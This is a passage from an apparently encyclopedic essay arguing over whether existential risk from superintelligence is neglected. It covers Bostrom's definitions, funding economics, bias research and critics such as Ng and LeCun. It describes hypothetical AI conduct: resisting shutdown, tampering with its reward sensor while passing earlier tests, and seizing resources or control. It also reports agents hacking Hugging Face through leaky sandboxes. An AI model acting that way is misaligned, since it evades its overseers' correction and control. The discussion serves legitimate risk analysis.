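# Superintelligence as an under-researched existential risk: the argument and the evidence

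## Superintelligence, existential risk and what it means to neglect a problem

Superintelligence usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Since the early 2000s, some philosophers, computer scientists and funders have argued that such systems could end human civilisation or permanently damage it, and that this possibility gets much less study than its stakes deserve. Others think the danger is overstated, or accept it but doubt that more research money is the remedy. Much of the disagreement depends on a few loosely used terms and on simple arithmetic about when an extra dollar does more good in a small field than in a large one.

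### Superintelligence and alignment

The idea of superintelligence predates the word. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, wrote about it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes his conclusion that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Much of the later literature is about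 that condition.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the modern definition of superintelligence in the late 1990s. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from original science to sound judgement and dealing with other people. The intellect can be made of anything, but its abilities must be broad. A machine that outdoes every mathematician at mathematics but judges people badly is not yet a superintelligence.

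In the United States, "superintelligence" now also has an official, much looser meaning. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order, signed that September, that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order borrows the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set. That definition would include a spam filter. Arguments about human extinction concern superintelligence in the older, narrower sense.

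A superintelligence could be dangerous without malfunctioning or bearing anyone ill will, if its makers gave it the wrong goal or let a means to the goal become the goal. Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* gives an example that people still use in one form or another. Someone tells a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts the whole solar system into one enormous computer to get the answer, killing the person who asked and everyone else. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend.

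AI safety research is a wider term, covering research meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, as opposed to capability research, which aims to make them more able. The contents list of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes assessing the risk of losing control of AI, evaluating systems, predicting their effects on society, building secure infrastructure for tests, and verifying that a system meets its specification. A count of only the people working on loss of control will be far smaller than a count of everyone working on these topics, though both counts could be correct.

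### Existential risk

Bostrom's 2002 paper also supplied the standard definition of an existential risk: one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Permanence is the test, and some appalling events fail it. Bostrom put a world war fought with conventional weapons outside the category, along with a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, revised the wording so that the extinction had to be premature and the lost development desirable. The later paper sorts existential catastrophes into four kinds:

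- humanity goes extinct before it reaches technological maturity, roughly the highest level of technology it could ever attain;
- it survives and never gets there;
- it gets there in a badly and irreparably flawed way;
- it gets there in good shape and later ruins its prospects.

Existential risks include both extinction and some outcomes that people survive. The reason for grouping them goes back to a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between 99% and 100% was very much greater, because only the last case takes away all the rest of history. Bostrom estimated that if a billion people live at a time for the billion years or so that the Earth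 may stay habitable, that history would include at least 10^16 lives of normal length. If extinction is so bad because of the lost future, then surviving but losing nearly all of that future is bad for the same reason. Bostrom calls the two "of comparable seriousness". One of his examples of the second is a rich and capable machine civilisation that has replaced biological minds and has no conscious experience.

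Bostrom states the argument's moral premises: lives have positive value, their values add up, and it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person already exists. Not everyone accepts them. The philosopher James Lenman has argued that it largely doesn't matter when humankind dies out, as long as it is not too soon. Bostrom answers that other moral outlooks also give weight to the survival of the human project, though perhaps less.

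Existential catastrophe is also hard to define. Extinction is easy to identify, but calling a surviving world a drastic failure takes a value judgement, and its permanence may be uncertain for centuries. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether the concept should refer to a loss of potential or to a loss of expected value. For example, humanity might fall under a worldwide tyranny that it has a small chance of escaping. If it does escape, its potential was never lost, so no existential catastrophe took place under the first definition, but under the second, the catastrophe happened when the tyranny began. Two experts who give different probabilities for "existential catastrophe from AI" may therefore be estimating different things.

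### An exotic risk

Even people who take the risk from superintelligence seriously admit that it is strange, because humans have never had to deal with an intellect far more able than their own. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom treats human survival over hundreds of thousands of years as good evidence that asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers are unlikely to wipe out humanity in the next hundred. We have no such evidence for new technologies, which he describes as threats "we have no track record of surviving".

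There is also no record of past accidents with superintelligence. Societies learned to manage fires, epidemics and car crashes by going through many of them, and insurers can use past cases to estimate how often such events happen. Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error cannot work for a disaster that leaves nobody able to learn from it. Failures of present-day AI systems provide some evidence, but how far it applies to a system much more capable than people is disputed.

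Connolly and colleagues describe scenarios in which machines threaten human survival as "once the exclusive domain of science fiction". A claim that resembles fiction is embarrassing to defend in a seminar or a budget meeting, which may help explain why a subject gets little study, but the resemblance doesn't affect whether the claim is true.

These features make the risk hard to estimate, but they don't make it large or small. We would expect a clean record so far whether the danger is real or imaginary. Bostrom replies that a cave is unsafe, in the sense that matters for a decision, if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This later proved physically impossible, but Bostrom counts it as a genuine risk given what people knew at the time. He seems right that nobody may treat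 an unmeasured risk as zero, but his argument doesn't help us rank the many disasters that nobody can quite rule out. To know where AI ranks among them, we need specific arguments about AI.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Whether a problem deserves more work is a separate matter from how frightening it is. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving devised a framework for comparing problems, and a widely used version appears in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* (80,000 Hours is an organisation that advises people on careers). What a donor wants to know is how much good one more dollar would do. The framework breaks that quantity into three ratios:

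good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The fractions on the right are, in order, importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is the value of solving the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in effort, usually a doubling, would solve. Neglectedness is higher when less is already spent on the problem, because each extra dollar is then a bigger proportional increase.

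The equation holds for any problem because the intermediate terms cancel, so it proves nothing on its own. It becomes useful only if we assume something about the middle ratio, that doubling the effort solves about the same share of the problem whether the field is small or large. This means returns are logarithmic. If R is the money in the field, the benefit is k × ln R plus a constant, where k is how much the field gets out of each proportional increase.

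Suppose two fields have the same k, and a donor has $10 million to give. In a field that already has $10 million, the gift doubles the total and yields ln 2, or about 0.69 units of benefit. In a field that already has $1 billion, it yields ln 1.01, or about 0.01 units. The gift therefore produces about seventy times as much benefit in the small field. The first dollar produces a hundred times as much, but the ratio falls because returns in the small field diminish as its funding grows. The donor would have to give $1 billion to the large field to produce 0.69 units there.

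Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, proposed logarithmic returns as a rough "law" for fields made up of many different problems, and pointed to American drug development, where the number of new drugs has grown roughly in a straight line while the resources going in grew exponentially. In a companion post, Cotton-Barratt explains how this could happen. A field might have about equal numbers of problems costing $1 million, $10 million and $100 million each, with the hard ones worth no more on average than the easy ones. Researchers who start with the easiest would then get the same benefit from each group, at ten times the cost of the group before.

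Cotton-Barratt expects the assumption to fail in some cases, including young fields. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in new ones. If benefit grew with the square root of money in both of the fields above, the smaller field's advantage would drop from about seventy times to about eight.

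A field may also need a minimum size before it works at all, with some trained supervisors, a shared method, and a few laboratories that can check one another's results. If that minimum were $50 million, raising a field's funding from $10 million to $20 million would achieve nothing, and the donor would do better to give to the billion-dollar field. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns may increase at very small scales but is not convinced, partly because the first people to look at a problem also find out whether anyone can solve it. A field's current size is also a poor guide to the value of the next dollar when one discovery is worth more than all the others together, or when a partial solution is worth almost nothing. For example, if half of an alignment method protects nobody, the benefit comes only when the method is complete.

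Neglect can also be reasonable. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which accounts for almost two thirds of the world's ill health. Very few institutes try to prevent ageing by addressing its causes, partly because many scientists believe the problem is very hard. 80,000 Hours therefore warns that neglectedness is a good sign only when others avoid a problem for bad reasons.

### Small, small for the stakes, or too small

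"Under-researched" can mean that few people and little money go to a subject. It can also mean that these resources are small relative to what is at stake, as when Bostrom wrote in 2013 that existential risks got strikingly little academic attention compared with less important topics. Or it can mean under-investment, where an additional dollar of spending would be worth more than it costs. Writers easily slip from one meaning to another, but only under-investment is a reason to spend more.

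A headcount or a budget can show that a field is small, but not that it receives too little investment, even when the stakes are enormous. Perpetual-motion machines receive very little funding, and a working one would be worth a fortune, but they should receive no more because they are physically impossible.

Less extreme cases work the same way. Suppose solving a problem would be worth $1 trillion and the field working on it spends $10 million a year, so that doubling the effort for a year costs another $10 million. If the doubling solves a thousandth of the problem, it produces $1 billion of benefit and the field is badly underfunded. If it solves one part in ten million, it produces $100,000 of benefit and most of the money is wasted. The size of the field and the stakes are the same in both cases. The extra spending breaks even if it solves one part in a hundred thousand. Because this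 threshold is low, arguments from very large stakes can succeed even if research is quite likely to fail, which is their real strength. But someone still has to give a reason to think research meets the threshold. The economist Charles Jones has built a fuller model of how much spending the risk would justify.

Bostrom does give a reason to suspect under-investment, which is that safety from an existential catastrophe is a public good. Whoever pays for it, even a large nation, receives only a small part of the benefit, and most of the people who would gain have not been born. Markets and governments tend to undersupply such goods, so a shortfall is likely if there is useful work to fund. But this argument does not establish how large the shortfall is, and it applies equally to risks that turn out not to be real.

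The size of a field and its stakes must also be measured for the same problem. 80,000 Hours notes that a narrow definition can make a problem look more pressing than a broad one would. Comparing the few people who work on aligning superintelligence with the total harm that AI of every kind might do makes the field look more neglected than it is. The field looks less neglected than it is if a count of people working on extinction risk includes every engineer who tests software for reliability.

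There are three main camps. The first holds that the risk is severe and too little studied. The second holds that it is overstated and already gets too much attention. The third may accept the danger but holds that money is no longer the main shortage. They disagree about how serious the risk is, how much research there was and is now, how much research the stakes would justify, and whether more would help.

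## The case that the risk is severe and too little studied

People who think superintelligence is a severe and neglected risk have to show that the danger is serious and that the shortage of research has some cause other than a sound judgement that there was little to find. Their case for the danger is mostly reasoning about machines that nobody has built yet, while they support the claim of neglect with economics, psychology experiments and what computer scientists report about their own field.

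### Five premises

Writers have restated the argument for danger many times since Bostrom's 2002 paper, most fully in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It comes down to five premises:

1. Machines can become far more capable than people.
2. They may do so quickly, once they can help to improve themselves.
3. Almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
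4. It is hard to give a system the goals its makers intend.
5. A mistake with such a system may be irreversible.

If all five are true, a developer could cause human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control, without meaning any harm.

There is a good deal of evidence that machines can far outdo people. *The Problem* (2024, updated December 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares computers with brains. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Connecting ten times as many chips can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain. Machines have also tended not to pause at the human level. The program AlphaGo Zero learned Go from scratch and could beat any human in three days, without training on human games. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner,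 so this is weaker evidence about politics or business, but it does count against a natural ceiling at human ability.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, thinks people also underrate what greater intelligence would bring. In a draft chapter on AI, he argues that human intelligence produced guns and money, which other animals had no way to foresee. He complains that the word "intelligence" instead makes people picture a clever professor, who is no match for a gun or a billionaire (Yudkowsky, 2006).

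How fast the change would come is much less certain. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, start from Good's intelligence explosion. Bostrom's book expresses the idea as a ratio, which Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, explains in a review:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to do so. People supply most of the effort at first, but beyond a "crossover point" the system does. If the system's effort is proportional to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows linearly. Growth therefore depends on how quickly further improvements get harder,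 which the formula does not specify.

Brundage collects several doubts on this point. Economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for many separate mental skills, so no single project could improve them all much faster than the rest of the world. Researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology speeds it up. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, suggested in 2015 that machines might hit a "wall" of growing complexity near the human level. Bengio later became one of the best-known people warning of the danger. He signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and in 2024 he and his co-authors warned in *Science* that humans could irreversibly lose control of AI.

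### Goals, and why they carry the most weight

Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. If so, a very intelligent machine would not necessarily know better than to harm people. Brundage gives the example of an agent as clever as Einstein whose only aim is to count the blades of grass in a yard. This would be odd in a human, but it isn't a contradiction. Some sceptics accept part of the thesis. When Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which steps of the argument he rejected, Caplan (2016) replied, "I agree AIs are not 'automatically nice.'"

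Bostrom also argues that agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones, including self-preservation, better technology and more resources. He calls this instrumental convergence, and it could give a machine with a strange goal reasons to interfere with the world around it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to stop people from switching it off because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. The reasoning applies only to systems that pursue goals over time, and not to a program that only classifies X-rays. MIRI thinks a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals in this way.

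People may also choose the goals badly. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, imagined an AI that is told to keep humans "safe and happy" and does so by sealing them in concrete coffins on heroin drips. A careful developer would never give such a crude instruction, so a subtler example is more worrying. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky's 2016 explanation of why the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was making AI a priority, gives one. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to get as much as it can of a numerical reward, such as the score in a video game. A more capable system, acting in the real world, could instead alter the sensor that reports its reward so that it always shows the maximum, and then keep people from repairing it. This would formally solve the problem its designers set. The system might be able to do this only once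 it had enough ability and enough access to the world, so it could pass every test beforehand.

Of the five premises, the difficulty of instilling goals matters most. If developers could reliably give a system the goals they intended, they would have much less to fear from its speed, and it would gather resources for their purposes. People could still misuse it, but that is a different danger. If developers can't, slow progress helps only if they notice the error while they can still correct it. Yudkowsky adds, however, that not knowing how to build a friendly AI isn't deadly to people who know they don't know, since they can decline to build one. The path to catastrophe he describes starts with a mistaken belief that the AI will be friendly. For that path to lead to catastrophe, alignment must be hard and failure must be hard to detect. Research directly addresses both problems, which is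 why people who hold this view are so concerned that there is little of it.

Critch and Krueger (2020) argue in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that increasingly capable AI systems could conceivably cause human extinction without ever reaching human-level or fully general intelligence. The case for severe risk may therefore depend less on superintelligence than it appears to, which makes it harder to refute by doubting that an intelligence explosion will happen.

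### How likely the danger has to be

An argument with many steps is easy to overrate. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, reports experiments in which people overestimated the chance that several likely things would all happen. If each of the five premises independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 0.9^5, or about 59%. At 70% each it would be about 17%, and at 50% about 3%. Because the premises are not independent and some catastrophes don't require all of them, these figures aren't estimates of the risk. But they show how two people who both find every premise plausible can assign very different probabilities to the conclusion.

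People who warn about the risk also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. MIRI expects human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods. Karnofsky's rough impression in 2016 was that a catastrophic accident did not have "a high overall likelihood", partly because he expected people to take precautions. He still called AI an outlier in importance because he compared causes by multiplying probability by stakes.

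Bostrom's 2013 paper takes the same reasoning much further. He calculates that with 10^16 future lives at stake, lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point (a probability of 10^-8) saves 100 million lives on average. In a footnote he concedes that moral theories of this kind have unresolved problems with extremely small chances. That concession matters because nobody can measure a change in probability that small, and someone could make the same calculation for almost any imaginable disaster. Karnofsky's version is easier to defend because it uses a probability that is debatable but not tiny. He put the chance of AI as transformative as the industrial revolution within 20 years at 10% or more.

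A reassuring analysis can lower our estimate of a risk only so far, because the analysis may be wrong. Bostrom takes this point from work by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. Suppose an expert calculates that a technology has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is a 1% chance that the calculation is seriously flawed, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is about one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of error. That possibility is a good reason to distrust anyone who puts the risk from AI at practically zero, and an equally good reason to distrust anyone who is nearly certain of doom.

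### Who pays for safety

A world with large research budgets could still neglect a real danger, partly because safety is, as Bostrom points out, a public good. Nobody can exclude others from the benefit, and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for anyone else. Suppose a country with 4% of the world's people could spend $1 billion on research that would bring the world $10 billion of benefit, spread evenly. The country would receive $400 million of that benefit and so lose $600 million, although the world as a whole would gain a net $9 billion. If the country considered only its own interests, it would refuse any such project whose worldwide benefit was less than 25 times its cost.

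A world government would solve that problem, but future generations would still have no vote on the risks taken today. Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives amounts to more than a million for each person now alive. He writes that future people would gladly pay the present generation for a little more caution but have no way to do so. Critch and Krueger quote Jason Matheny, who wrote in 2007 that policymakers may not plan far beyond the current administration and that risk assessments rarely value future generations.

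AI companies have a further reason to spend too little on safety research. A company that reaches the market first keeps the profits, but it can lose no more than it is worth. For a firm worth $1 trillion, a catastrophe costing $100 trillion is financially no worse than one costing $1 trillion, and no one could sue it after human extinction. Competition makes this worse, because a company that pauses for more safety research may lose customers to one that doesn't. Karnofsky worried that institutions "racing" to deploy powerful systems would take too few precautions.

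These incentives would lead the world to spend less than it should, but not to spend almost nothing. A country's 4% share of the benefit includes the survival of all its own citizens, so a government that believed in the risk would pay for a good deal of cheap research out of self-interest. Governments already fund climate science, which is also a public good. Companies have a reason to do at least some alignment work too, because they earn money by selling AI that does what customers ask. When research on a possible extinction is very scarce, the more likely explanation is that the people with money didn't believe in the danger or had never thought about it.

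### Habits of judgement

Psychologists have found several reasons why people might fail to take such a danger seriously. One is availability, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Yudkowsky's 2008 survey describes people on flood plains who refuse even heavily subsidised insurance, apparently because they can't picture a flood worse than those they have seen. Dams and levees can make this worse by stopping the small floods that would have kept people wary. No one has experienced human extinction, so availability should lead people to underestimate its likelihood.

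People are also poor at responding to scale. In one experiment that Yudkowsky describes, researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. In another experiment, on chlorinated drinking water, the amount people would pay rose only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23, when the risk of death rose 600-fold. If people respond in the same way to larger disasters, a threat to all of humanity will get little more attention than a threat to one country.

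People also judge danger by how others react. In experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke came into a room from under a door. When people were alone, 75% left to report it. When three unsuspecting people were together, someone reported it only 38% of the time, and a person sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it only 10% of the time. Each person looked to the others for a sign of danger and saw them sitting calmly. Yudkowsky thinks something similar happens when people ask why, if a risk is real, more isn't being done about it.

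These results may not fully carry over to AI, because the tax answers were hypothetical and a room filling with smoke is a much plainer sign of danger than a chain of philosophical premises. Availability can also make people overestimate a risk. The same survey reports that people greatly overestimate rare causes of death, and that their errors closely follow what newspapers cover. Films about killer robots may therefore make an AI catastrophe seem more likely than it is. Davies and Roy-Stang, who apply research on bias to AI, note that attitudes range from total support to total opposition. Bias could affect people at either end.

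Yudkowsky warns against using psychology to win the argument. He writes that any true idea that makes people uncomfortable will seem to match at least one known psychological error, so critics should first show that their opponents have the facts wrong. His advice applies to both sides. The experiments are a reason not to treat public calm as evidence of safety, but they don't show that the calm is mistaken.

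The same problem weakens a claim in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that history is full of catastrophic risks that people minimised and ignored. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, highlights the passage in its review. Such cases exist, but Yudkowsky's 2008 survey explains why a list of them proves less than it seems to. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, there were warning signs about its rubber seals. Preventing the disaster would have required engineers to act on every warning that looked equally serious, most of which we have forgotten because nothing happened. To know how informative an ignored warning is, we would also need to count the false alarms.

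### Reasons from inside the universities

Research topics also depend on what universities reward. Bostrom suggested in 2002 that existential risks got little systematic study because the gravest ones came from technologies that people had only begun to understand, and because the subject was speculative, interdisciplinary and depressing. In a 2006 draft, Yudkowsky wrote that researchers had no past accidents to count, no precise model to calculate from and, as far as he could tell, no major works on catastrophic risk from AI to cite. A young academic could not easily build a career on the earlier literature, which Brundage described even in 2015 as mostly conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and journalists' books.

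Critch and Krueger were both AI researchers, which makes their account useful. When they wrote in 2020, they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length. Their preface offers four possible reasons:

- Existential safety involves so many present and future people that it is a difficult objective for any single researcher to pursue.
- Computer scientists had no custom of writing about the harm their work might do.
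- Most of the relevant work also helps with smaller problems of safety and ethics, so researchers tend to explain it in those terms.
- The idea first became popular through science fiction, and sensational press coverage put some academics off.

Other computer scientists support their point about custom. Critch and Krueger quote a 2018 statement in which Brent Hecht and colleagues complained that the profession looked at its own work through "rose-colored glasses". Hecht and colleagues compared this to doctors writing about a treatment's benefits and leaving out its side effects. They wanted peer reviewers to demand that computing papers discuss both the good and bad effects of the work.

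Some of the apparent neglect comes from how researchers describe their work. If a paper on making a robot switch off safely discusses only factory accidents, a search for papers on extinction will miss it, even though the method might help with a far more capable system. How much of the neglect this explains depends on whether methods for today's systems will still work on stronger ones. Critch and Krueger warn that methods that fail to carry over could create a false sense of security. In 2013, Bostrom expected that if money for existential risk did arrive, much of it would go to minor risks that established disciplines could study with familiar methods, while machine superintelligence stayed neglected.

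In 2016 Karnofsky assessed the same field as a potential donor and called the cause "highly neglected in important respects". There was plenty of AI research, but little of it dealt with potential dangers, and the few organisations that did had little contact with mainstream AI researchers. He judged that the field's culture and institutions gave leading researchers little incentive to take part. Apart from Elon Musk, Open Philanthropy knew of no private funder working on the problem on a similarly large scale, and government funders seemed to face heavy constraints. Karnofsky also listed reasons to doubt his conclusion. Several rich AI laboratories had expressed interest in reducing the risks, and he thought they might pursue essentially every useful line of work without his help.

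### Had the experts looked?

All of these explanations depend on the small size of the field being a mistake. But able people may have considered the problem, concluded that it was imaginary or hopeless, and returned to other work. In that case the lack of research would be evidence against the risk, just as the lack of research on perpetual motion is evidence against perpetual motion.

The strength of that evidence depends on how many researchers have examined the problem. In an invented example, a problem has a 50% chance of being real. An able researcher who examines it has an 80% chance of taking it up if it is real, and a 10% chance if it isn't. If we know that a researcher examined the problem and did not take it up, the chance that it is real falls to 18%. If the researcher did not take it up but there was only a 10% chance that they had examined it, the chance falls only to 48%.

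People whose argument relies on the risk being neglected must show, rather than assume, that most experts had not examined it. Karnofsky provides some of the little direct evidence. In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers for a confidential conversation, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and 25 agreed. About three quarters of the conversations were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. Most of the researchers did not seem to have spent significant time on the potential risks of advanced AI. Those who had a view mostly supported Open Philanthropy's aims, and a couple were highly sceptical.

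The researchers who spoke to Open Philanthropy were a small and unrepresentative group. A few prominent people whom it expected to be highly sceptical declined to talk, and they may have been the ones who had thought about the question and rejected it. Researchers may also be polite to a foundation that is planning to give out grants, so their general support is weak evidence. They had less reason to give the impression that they hadn't thought about the subject. The argument relies on that impression, which supports the claim that most AI researchers' silence about the risk around 2016 did not reflect a considered judgment.

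Muehlhauser (2012) traces the worry about superintelligence to a 1951 lecture in which Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1959, six years before his better-known paper. Both were brief speculations about machines that did not exist, so they don't substitute for the detailed study that later writers found missing.

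People who find the argument unconvincing have little reason to spend years studying the problem, so agreement among those who do does not prove that the risk is real either. Karnofsky acknowledged the danger of an "echo chamber", in which Open Philanthropy's closest advisers and the effective altruism movement (whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and careers) reinforced one another's views. Seeking out sceptics was partly a way to test for this.

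The reply has also weakened over time. In 2016 it was reasonable to say that most AI researchers had never seriously considered the question. Since then the subject has become an academic field, and Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone have written its history in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. A well-informed researcher who dismisses the risk today has probably heard the argument, and their reasons need an answer.

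## The view that the risk is overstated and gets too much attention

Critics of the case for severe risk reject different parts of it. Some think the scenario is a fantasy, or too remote to study usefully. Others expect powerful AI but think it will spread as electricity did, slowly enough for ordinary safeguards to work. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the calculations that make a tiny reduction in the risk look enormously valuable. Other critics care most about the problems that the warnings draw attention away from, or about who profits from the warnings. These views have different implications for research funding, and some of the critics want more research of another kind.

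### Implausible, or too far away

In November 2014, soon after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, the website Edge published *The Myth Of AI*, a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Lanier (2014) objected to the belief that algorithms are leading to a new being with supreme power, not to the algorithms themselves. He thought this belief repeated an old religious idea in technical language. He asked people to imagine cheap, 3D-printed drones that kill at random. Society would have to stop the drones from spreading whether terrorists or an AI program sent them out, he argued, and talk of AI takes attention away from that political problem.

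The psychologist Steven Pinker commented that fears of robot tyrants project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Natural selection gave some primates a drive to dominate, but a machine can be clever without wanting to rule anyone. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) agrees, but answers that the danger doesn't depend on such a drive, because a machine with almost any goal would have reasons to seize resources, an idea called instrumental convergence. Jaron Lanier argues that a program with no way of acting can't hurt anyone. MIRI replies that humans rule the planet because of their intelligence, not their limbs. Lanier is right about a program that can't act, but a capable program may find ways of acting that its makers didn't plan.

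Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known version of the argument that the risk is too distant to work on now. In an interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a terrible problem in hundreds of years, but nobody could do anything productive about it now. His evidence was that translation programs had been trained on nearly all the parallel texts in English and Chinese, yet translated far worse than people who had read a tiny fraction of them. He concluded that human-level AI would need very different algorithms. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he repeated the comparison at a conference that March.

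Ng's argument is about tractability, so he could have accepted that the stakes were enormous and still thought that research on unknown future machines would be wasted. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Dafoe and Russell reply to a related argument by the AI researcher Oren Etzioni. In Etzioni's survey, 67.5% of respondents expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years, which Etzioni described as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Russell had given that answer himself and was still worried. Climate change also unfolds over decades, and Bostrom's book explicitly did not claim that a breakthrough was near. Dafoe and Russell also warn about confident denials, citing the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the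 nuclear chain reaction.

AI progress since then has largely refuted the argument from distance. Ng spoke of hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, and his example of poor machine translation is out of date. Researchers can also now run experiments on capable systems instead of guessing what they will be like. But people who warned of the risk also expected slow progress. In 2014, MIRI wrote that it and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than leading AI scientists, whose median estimate was a 50% chance by 2050. MIRI wanted work to start early because it thought the problem needed several decades of careful preparation. If that was right, faster progress makes the risk more urgent but also leaves less time for research to help.

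The claim that the risk is implausible has held up better, because more capable systems are not necessarily uncontrollable. Its most prominent defender is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. The Korean article *Yann LeCun: "AI Ruling Humanity Is Science Fiction"* (Park, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Seoul that today's AI mostly reproduces knowledge people already have, except in mathematics and software development. He expects progress to come gradually in many fields, so that no all-powerful AI can suddenly appear, and he thinks that with proper standards AI development is safer than building jet aircraft. The exception for software is important because writing software is part of how people build AI. He also wants a new kind of system that can predict the results of its actions, and the limits of today's language models would be weak evidence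 about how safe that system would be. Jets became safe through decades of research and accident investigation, which is a reason to fund AI safety research.

LeCun is equally calm about the incidents of 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his explanation that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their isolated test environments were leaky. This explanation fits the case for danger better than he suggests, because Bostrom and Russell worry about machines that pursue an assigned goal by means nobody wanted. LeCun thinks competent engineers can prevent that, but the incidents don't show whether they could still do so with a much more capable system.

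According to Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, Ng now calls the warnings "much more science fiction than science". In 2023 he put the chance of AI causing human extinction at about one in 10 million over a century. With eight billion people alive, that is 800 expected deaths in a hundred years, which would justify very little spending. (Superforecasters, people with strong records in prediction contests, also give low estimates, though far higher than his.) Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from AI that could threaten the species. Ng's estimate would roughly meet that standard. But it is very hard to be sure of such a small number, and the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong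 could outweigh the estimate itself.

### A normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will change the world only as fast as institutions can adapt. Their argument allows for AI to be powerful, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

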